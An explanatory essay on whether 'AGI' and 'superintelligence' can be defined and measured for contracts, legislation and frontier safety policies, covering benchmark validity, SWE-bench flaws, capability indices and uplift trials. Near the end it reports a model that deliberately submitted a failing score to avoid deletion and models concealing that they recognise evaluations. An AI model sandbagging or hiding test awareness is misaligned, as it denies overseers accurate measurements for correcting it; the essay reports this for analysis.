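Timing people on such tasks is expensive. METR has typically used about four attempts per task, so 50 tasks of 40 hours each would need 8,000 hours of skilled work, more than three times as much as the whole original study. Many of those attempts would fail and would not count towards the average. Experts can estimate the times instead, as they already had for 29 per cent of the tasks in the 228-task version, but then the scale is based on opinions about how long people take rather than on measured times.

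Some of the new tasks are also hard to measure because no program can mark them. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

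The November results therefore suggest that whether the best models are human-level at AI research depends on the task. They can do work that takes a skilled person a week if a program can mark it, but on tasks that need judgement they either did worse than people or only just reached an acceptable standard.

### Is "human-level" a property of the system at all?

Majumdar argues that "human-level intelligence" is a "sociological comparison" and can't serve as a theoretical definition of AGI, an objection that better data would not resolve. People vary with culture, education and the tools they have, so there is no natural group to compare a machine with. Majumdar adds that even a representative group would not provide a standard of generality, because human abilities are suited to the particular world people live in. For example, people fail at large sums that are trivial for a computer,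 and they understand what others mean partly because they share so much experience.

Legislators can accept all of this and still use comparisons with people, because a law doesn't need a theoretical definition. In negligence cases, judges ask whether someone took as much care as a reasonable person would have, and they choose the comparison to suit the activity. English courts compare a doctor with an ordinary competent doctor. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a qualified one. Patent offices ask whether an invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the relevant field.

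These examples support narrow comparisons better than broad ones. Courts compare a driver's driving with that of other drivers, and never have to decide whether someone matches a reasonable person at everything. A regulator could similarly test whether a system is as good as the median accountant at finding errors in company accounts, given the same time and software.

The reasonable person is also a standard of how people ought to behave, so a judge can call a common practice careless without testing a sample of drivers. A claim that an AI system matches the median accountant is about how accountants actually perform, so somebody has to test accountants to check it. Judges also apply the standard to one act after it has happened, while a developer needs to know whether a rule will apply to a model before releasing it. If the law said only "human-level", the developer would have to guess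 which people and tasks a court would later choose.

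## What happened when contracts and governments used the terms themselves?

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. For years, under their contract, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026).

OpenAI's published definition of AGI, in its 2018 Charter, was systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". The Charter also gives OpenAI the mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and a clause that kept AGI from a single investor, Microsoft, fitted that mission. But the definition was too loose to settle a dispute between OpenAI, which would recover its rights if AGI came early, and Microsoft, which would keep them if AGI never came.

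### A definition in dollars

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a different definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI had capped what its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could earn, and its systems would count as AGI only once they could generate the maximum total profits due to those investors, about $100 billion. The agreement was secret. The figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and Willison takes it from another outlet's summary of the report.

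Accountants can measure profits, unlike "most economically valuable work". But the reported test was the *ability* to generate profits, so someone would have had to forecast them. A system that earned $5 billion a year would need 20 years to make $100 billion, while one that earned $50 billion a year would need two. Unless the agreement set a time limit, both could pass.

Profits also depend on more than a system's capabilities. If a rival gave away an equally capable model, OpenAI's expected profits would fall and AGI, by this definition, would be further away, even though no model had become less capable. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors. It matched the most they could ever receive, so Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay investors in full.

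### From a panel to a date

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The word "now" suggests that OpenAI had not needed outside approval before. Microsoft gained most from this change, since OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights just by declaring AGI.

A panel still needs a definition to apply. In February 2026 the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" remained the same but did not say what it was, so nobody outside the companies can be sure whether it was still the $100 billion test. If it was, the panel's main job would have been to make a financial forecast, and accountants might have been better qualified to do that than computer scientists.

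The October agreement also let Microsoft keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or 2030 ended, whichever came first. A deadlock among the experts could therefore prolong those rights by only a few years.

In April 2026 the companies went further and set dates for the other main terms. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence to its models and products would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and the news site The Verge both infer that the AGI clause no longer applies, and the new terms are hard to read any other way.

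The licence's 2032 end date is easy to check, but by adopting it the companies gave up the link between the contract and its original purpose. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2029, by any definition, Microsoft will have a licence to use it for another three years. OpenAI can now license the same technology to others, which may serve some of the original purpose in another way.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to renegotiate, because it wanted to sell its products through any cloud provider, which the new agreement allows. The end of the clause therefore doesn't prove that AGI was impossible to define. But the companies described the benefit of the new terms as "greater predictability". Despite having seven years and ample legal help to find a workable test of AGI, they ended up with a contract that doesn't seem to require one.

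### Super intelligence by order

The US government has changed its term for artificial intelligence without changing the meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and "AI" with "SI". According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the change applies to letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents from then on. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

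The order's term "Super Intelligence" includes everything that a federal statute already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people have set. Spam filters and software that suggests what to watch next both qualify. The order therefore changed the name but not the legal definition, which only Congress can amend.

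The president may ask Congress to do so. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition. In early December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump called the new term "much more accurate" and said the technology "might be too super" at times.

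AI developers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at almost everything. Officials who follow the order now use nearly the same word for software as ordinary as a spam filter. This does little harm in a press release, but a legislator who wants to regulate superintelligence in the developers' sense can no longer rely on the word alone.

On the day of the order, six AI companies also signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms more critically, as saying that the companies should press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. Despite the accord's name, its commitments concern how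 a company runs itself, so a company can carry out an audit or report to its board without anyone measuring how intelligent its models are.

### Could an official apply the definition?

Some members of Congress have tried to define superintelligence in its stronger sense. In September 2025 the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit", all of these characteristics:

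- **Autonomy:** it can operate effectively by itself "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- **Human comparison:** it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including those related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
- **Self-modification:** it can "potentially" change its own functions, and the changes "could plausibly" let it escape human control, at "substantial and unprecedented" risk to humanity.

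Suppose an official has full access to a new model and must decide whether it qualifies. The words "can easily be modified" are useful because without them a developer could submit the model with its best tools switched off. OpenAI greatly improved one model's results on puzzle games by changing two settings, which was surely easy. Further training might take weeks and cost millions, and the official would have to decide whether that also counts as easy.

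The autonomy clause mainly lacks a number for the length of time. The official could use METR's time horizons and treat a task that takes a person a working week as a "long stretch". But METR's tasks mostly come with clear instructions, so a good result on them would be weak evidence that a system can work in "open-ended environments".

The human comparison has the same problems as "human-level", because the bill doesn't specify which humans or list the domains. The choice between "domains" and "tasks" could also change the result. GPT-5 earned 57 per cent of the marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but full marks in only two of ten domains. If each mark counted as a task, it would match a well-educated adult on most tasks but not in most domains. It also scored zero for storing new memories. That might disqualify it if "including" means a system must match people at learning, but not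 if learning is only one of the things counted.

The self-modification clause is too easy to satisfy in one respect and too hard in another. Because it uses both "potentially" and "could plausibly", it might cover any model that can edit its own code. But the official must also find that the risks to humanity are substantial and unprecedented. That finding is the point of the rule, and a definition should help the official reach it. Read literally, "unprecedented" would also exclude the second such system built, though a court would probably not read it that way.

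The definition would have poor reliability, because two competent officials could easily disagree about whether a model meets it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill reduces this problem by basing developers' duties on computing power instead. Developers who train a system with more than a set amount must hand over information or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The Department of Energy would use the definition of superintelligence only to advise Congress on whether such systems might emerge and what to do about them, with nationalisation among the options.

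A vague term is tolerable when a government only wants to study a danger, since it can do that without knowing exactly where the danger begins. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an analysis from a research group that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, supports the bill largely because it would keep the government informed.

### Twenty years in prison for a looser definition

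Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would give the word much greater legal consequences. In September 2026, six days before Trump's order, they unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence similarly to the earlier bill, but with fewer conditions.

| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
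|---|---|---|
| Level | Matches or exceeds human performance | Matches or exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "Most domains or tasks" | "A broad range of domains or tasks" |
| Also required | Autonomy and risky self-modification | Nothing |
| Other way to qualify | None | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
| Consequence | Advice to Congress | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

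A system could therefore count as superintelligent by matching people across a broad range of tasks, without exceeding them at any. Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), describes the definition as covering a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which is what most readers would expect "superintelligence" to mean. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor could argue that chatbots already on sale qualify and cite the *Nature* article by Chen and his co-authors on the breadth of today's models.

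In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office describes the aim as stopping companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Broad ability is a questionable indicator that a machine cannot be controlled. A versatile model that its owners can reliably switch off would meet the legislation's definition, while a narrow hacking program that nobody could stop would meet it only if it could also disempower humanity.

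The disempowerment test is closer to what worries Sanders and Casar, but nobody can safely let a system try, so an official would have to infer the ability from smaller tests. The summary also counts "undermining the U.S. government" as a form of disempowerment, and some people would say an effective propaganda tool can do that.

American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing rule about crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to estimate the risk in an imagined typical case, and could not tell how much risk was enough. An AI regulator would have a real model to examine, but would have the same difficulty telling how much ability is enough.

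Sanders and Casar could reply that while their bill paused advanced development, a new federal agency with a board of expert advisers would have time to write clearer rules. They might also welcome some uncertainty, because a developer who fears prison will stay well away from anything the definition might cover. But the bill would eventually let companies deploy advanced systems with federal approval, and its definition is much too loose to separate work that a company can get approved from work that can send its staff to prison. Cappelletti reports that the bill has little chance in the present Congress, which leaves its sponsors time to tighten the definition.

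### Advice that varied with the definition

A vague term can affect policy before anyone puts it into law. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the Day After AGI exercises run by the research organisation RAND. Participants face an acute crisis for US national or economic security that is also a sign of more powerful AI to come. Someone playing the National Security Advisor then leads them through what the crisis means.

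*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that participants' recommendations in the 2024 exercises "varied dramatically" depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had to prepare. This is modest evidence, because the review covers it in a single sentence without figures. The two causes are also hard to separate, because someone with a more demanding definition of AGI will usually expect to have more time.

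The finding is still plausible. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the first system with an ability, widespread use of that ability, and its measurable effects on society. An official responsible for jobs can wait for evidence of those effects before acting, but one who worries about weapons may have to act when the first system exists, even if the developer never releases it. If both say "when AGI arrives", they may recommend very different timetables without noticing that they mean different events.

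Agreeing on a definition would remove only some of this disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk. They recommend that planners choose observable events that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, the leading models would progress from one-week projects to three-week projects in less than six months, at least on tasks that a program can mark.

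## Do tests of AI systems measure what their names say?

An official who had to apply one of these bills would probably start with existing test results. AI researchers call a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method a *benchmark*, and they often describe it by the ability they hope it measures, such as reasoning or software engineering. That description is a claim about construct validity, and it needs evidence, just as a similar claim about an IQ test does.

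Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often researchers provide such evidence. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for benchmarks of language models, then used a language model to discard papers that clearly didn't fit. A team of 29 experts reviewed the remaining 522, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

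Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what their benchmark was supposed to measure. But the reviewers considered almost half of those definitions contested, so only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid. Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without these, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to a better model or to chance.

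These figures involve some judgement by the reviewers. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which might be better or worse.

Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the ability they want to measure, test only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of reused questions, guard against models having seen the answers, report sample sizes and uncertainty, study the errors models make, and explain why the test is valid. They apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. A model has to read, reason and calculate to solve each problem, so a wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 37, which a program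 evaluates, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count against the model's reasoning.

### Which claim does the score support?

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence it needs. Their main example is a model that does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

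- **It can answer other questions of this kind.** The questions must cover the subject properly (*content validity*), and the result must hold in other settings (*external validity*).
- **It would pass a real doctoral exam.** Somebody must also show that GPQA scores predict exam results (*criterion validity*).
- **It can reason scientifically.** This claim needs construct validity as well. GPQA scores should agree with other tests of reasoning, and should not simply reflect how many facts a model has memorised.

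The evidence for GPQA supports the narrow claim reasonably well but only weakly supports the claim about reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues add *consequential validity*, which concerns the consequences of acting on a score. An employer who took a high GPQA score as proof of general reasoning might replace staff with a system that can't do their jobs.

This approach helps legislators because a benchmark that can't support a broad rule may still support a narrow one. But the claims that matter most for safety are hard to check this way. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies the framework to properties such as situational awareness, roughly a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. It leaves out criterion validity, which is how well a test agrees with an established measure, because no such measure exists for these properties.

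### Why a test for people may mislead about machines

Some abilities usually go together in people, so examiners can test one and infer the others. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A student who solves them can presumably multiply larger numbers too. Bean and colleagues point out that language models struggled with larger numbers, so a good AIME score would not have predicted how well they handled them. Giving a model a calculator fixes that problem, but test designers can't easily foresee every case in which a model has one ability and lacks another that usually accompanies it in people.

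SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, is a similar case. A model receives the code of a real open-source program and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix. Small test programs, hidden from the model, then check whether the fixed code works. Brand and Denain, who reviewed the benchmark for the research group Epoch AI, describe its tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar projects.

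If a person passed these tests, an employer would expect the project to be able to use the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the hidden tests. METR adjusted this figure for the reviewers' strictness, because they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written repairs that the projects had actually adopted. Some of the AI's code was merely untidy, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem.

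METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Unlike most human programmers, they had one attempt and no feedback, and better instructions might have helped. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Still, the finding shows that a score of 60 per cent did not mean a model could deal with 60 per cent of a project's faults.

### Is there one ability behind all the scores?

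If single benchmarks are unreliable guides, a regulator might combine many of them. This makes more sense because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70 per cent in another dataset, although up to three factors explained more of the variation than would be expected by chance.

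*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single factor explains 90 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from only 19 models and five benchmarks, and from principal component analysis, which counts the quirks of individual benchmarks together with what they share (*One Capability or Many?*, 2026). A single factor also stood out in factor analysis, which separates the two. That factor explained as much variation as nine and a half benchmarks, while the next explained less than one benchmark's worth, which is no more than random numbers could produce.

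A strong common factor in test scores need not reflect a single ability. Shoe size and reading ability rise together in schoolchildren because both depend on age. AI models' scores may rise together because training a larger model on more data usually improves most of them at once. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Differences in size could therefore account for about half of the variation in that factor (0.70² = 0.49).

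Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models of the same size and generation, as they would compare children of the same age. If the correlations mostly disappeared, scale would be the better explanation. In the meantime, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) is right to call the analogy with human psychology "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

Under either explanation, a forecaster can predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. But if scale is the cause, the prediction could fail once a developer trains a model heavily on one skill and neglects the rest. The pattern already has exceptions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations are based on as few as five models. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill therefore needs a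 test of that skill, even if the common factor is strong.

### How to build one score from many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale even if they have never taken the same test. This also helps with *saturation*, which happens when the leading models get nearly full marks on a benchmark and it can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

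score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When C equals D, the model scores 50 per cent. METR's time horizons use a similar curve, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take to do it, while this method infers difficulty from the models' scores.

Suppose α is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 73 per cent on the easy one and 27 per cent on the hard one. By the formula, A is one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are two units apart. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73 per cent, so it is one unit above that benchmark and two units above A. This puts B three units above the easy benchmark, where the formula predicts a score of about 95 per cent.

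Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using a program to search for the values that best fit all the scores. They had scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs, less than a fifth. The results are least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixes its published scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. A score of 150 therefore means "about as capable as GPT-5", but doesn't show what such a model can do. Ho and colleagues make the scores more informative by comparing their estimates with METR's time horizons, and find that the two are closely related (R² = 0.85).

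They also acknowledge that no single number can fully capture what a model can do. Anthropic's models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's did the opposite. Two models with the same index could therefore differ much in their ability at the task a rule covers. Adding new results can also change the estimates for old models, so a law that used the index would have to specify a version.

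### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an earlier test. Software engineers had checked 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and the company kept 500. By February 2026 the best model was solving 80.9 per cent of them. That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the test.

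One reason was faulty marking. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked whether the model had repaired faults that the description left out.

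Those 82 problems are about 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every fair problem and no flawed one would have scored about 84 per cent. If a law had set a threshold at 90 per cent, a model could have reached it only by guessing what the tests checked for or by having seen the answers. Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

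Some of the answers were in the models' training data, which researchers call *contamination*. The problems come from public code, which developers also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in up to 15 rounds per problem. In some cases, all three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the problem. Google's model could give the line numbers of the repair from a problem's identification number alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible.

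Unfair marking lowered the scores and contamination raised them. These errors may not cancel out, because they affect each model differently.

Careful work can fix much of this. Engineers can correct the hidden tests, although OpenAI needed several rounds of expert review to find the flaws. Designers can keep new questions secret, as OpenAI did for GDPval, its test of professional tasks. But Bean and colleagues note that developers gradually adopt whatever methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, so a model can become too well adapted to it without having seen any of the questions. Designers would then need to replace the test, and a regulator would have to work out which score on the new one matched the old threshold.

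### How much does luck matter near a pass mark?

Even a flawless benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that could answer at least 80 per cent of all possible questions on some subject, and a regulator tests models on 100 questions picked at random. If the model would get a proportion p of all the questions right, and the test has n questions, then:

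standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that would get 85 per cent of all the questions right, the standard error on a 100-question test is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100), or about 3.6 percentage points. This model should need the safeguards, but has about a 7 per cent chance of scoring below 80 and being exempted. A model that would get 75 per cent right should not need them, but has about a 15 per cent chance of scoring 80 or more.

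A company could exploit this by running the test three times with new questions and reporting only the lowest result. The stronger model's chance of falling below the threshold would then rise from 7 to about 19 per cent.

A model that scores exactly 80 on such a test has a 95 per cent range of roughly 72 to 88. The US Supreme Court objected to Florida's IQ rule partly because the rule ignored this sort of range. For AI tests, it is fairly easy to narrow this range by adding questions, since a model doesn't get tired. With 1,600 questions, the range would shrink to 78 to 82, provided the questions were different enough from each other. The legislators would still have to decide what to do with a model whose range included the threshold. If missing a dangerous model is the worse error, they could apply the safeguards whenever the top of the range reached 80.

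Adding questions to a test won't correct an error that affects the whole test. If a model had seen a tenth of the answers in training, a longer test with the same proportion of seen answers would only give a more precise estimate of the inflated score.

### When a low score hides an ability

A low score may mean that the testers failed to get the best performance out of a model. Trying to do so through better instructions, tools or further training is called *elicitation*. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software and raised the limits it used to run models on SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher.

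Better elicitation can reduce this error, but testers can never be sure that they have tried everything, so a low score shows only that these testers didn't find the ability. A fairly earned high score does show that the model has it. A company that will face restrictions above some score also has little reason to look hard, so a regulator might want someone else to run the test.

A model may also affect the result if it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes a model that worked out all the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 revealed this recognition in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from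 11 per cent, so testers can't rely on a model's output to show whether it has recognised a test.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, based on tests of models before their release. Monitoring typically means having another AI system review a model's actions and written reasoning. If that works less well, testers will find it harder to tell whether a model suspected it was being tested.

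A test result can be right even if the model recognises the test. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and their marks still reflect something of what they can do. Recognition matters for a test of ability if the model has some reason to fail, and in that case further training on the task may bring out the hidden ability. Tests of behaviour are harder to fix. Testers can make them more realistic, but if a model always suspects a test, they cannot observe how it acts when it believes that nobody is testing it.

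## How do AI companies turn dangerous capabilities into thresholds?

AI companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone has settled these doubts about tests. Since 2023 the leading developers have published rules for such decisions, usually called frontier safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with such a policy in 2025. Most of these policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. The policies began as voluntary promises, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

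### Why the frameworks name specific dangers

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI first describes how a model could contribute to severe harm (a *threat model*) and then sets "thresholds we can measure". It does this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI adds a danger to this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse, according to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*.

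General intelligence would do badly on these criteria. There is no agreed way to measure it, and it isn't a harm in itself. A company also couldn't use a single score for general intelligence to decide which precautions a model needs. If a model can help a novice grow a pathogen, the company can block certain biology questions. If it can break into well-defended computers, the company needs to isolate it during testing.

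Requiring a danger to be measurable leaves some dangers without a threshold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI keeps a separate list of "research categories" for dangers it doesn't yet understand well or can't yet test properly. They include models that copy themselves without permission and models that deliberately do badly on tests. These dangers may be as serious as a cyberattack, but nobody knows how to set a threshold for them.

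### How three companies word two thresholds

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. OpenAI published the second version of its framework in April 2025 and has been working on a replacement since the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table summarises one biological and one AI-research threshold from each company. For Google DeepMind, it uses the September 2025 wording.

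| | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with "basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or progress runs at "double the rate" because of AI |
| OpenAI ("High") | Gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Is worth as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 |
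| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past |

The biological thresholds are all based on the worry that a model could supply expertise an attacker lacks. They all use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", which leave a great deal to judgement. The AI-research thresholds differ more. Anthropic gives a number for the speed-up, Google DeepMind gives none, and OpenAI compares the model to a colleague. OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", which would apply if AI made a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months.

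### What the revisions changed

Anthropic has made some of its descriptions more precise. In May 2026 it revised a threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons, which now concerns a well-funded team that could use a model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic explains in footnotes that "few" means something like hundreds, and that the comparison is with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Fixing the year is sensible because, if each model were compared with the one before it, small advances could add up to a large one without any single model adding much.

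Anthropic has become less precise about how to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It acknowledges in its policy that it can't say in advance which tests will decide this, and asks for a "strong argument" for safety instead. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" in practice than it expected. Its commitment to pause has also become weaker. According to GovAI, the first version of the policy, in 2023, set out capability levels with the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful company would let less careful ones set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear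 lead, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in others.

OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing "low" from "medium" risk that year, so that it only had to decide whether a model was High or Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for *safety cases*, structured arguments like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. A safety case can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the argument succeeds than to check whether a model scored above 80.

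Google DeepMind, by contrast, has mostly adjusted its levels. It sharpened the definitions of its Critical Capability Levels in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and added a set called Tracked Capability Levels in some areas in April 2026.

### From a sentence to a decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company applies such a written threshold to a decision. The threshold, worded much as it is today, was whether the model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a biological weapon. In one threat model, this person has the motive but doesn't know how to acquire a dangerous agent. Because Anthropic couldn't ask novices to make a weapon, it used proxy tests, including virology questions and a trial with human participants.

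The trial measured *uplift*, or how much better people do with a model than without it. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Outside experts marked the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent, give or take 13 points. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, averaged 42 (give or take 11), and those with Opus 4 averaged 63 (give or take 13). Opus 4's uplift was therefore about 2.5 (63 ÷ 25).

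Anthropic had estimated in advance that an uplift of 5 or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. A result between these marks serves as an early warning before the model reaches the dangerous level. Opus 4's uplift was just under 2.8. But if both averages were wrong by the full margin in opposite directions, the uplift could be as low as 50 ÷ 38, or 1.3, or as high as 76 ÷ 12, or 6.3. Such errors are unlikely, but the trial was too imprecise to show which side of either mark the model was on.

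Beyond these scores, the process relies on assumptions and judgment rather than measurement. Anthropic derived the marks of 2.8 and 5 from assumptions about how often attackers would succeed without AI and how much harm they would do, and there is little data on either. Experts then had to judge how much a good written plan would help someone in a laboratory, and executives had to decide what to do.

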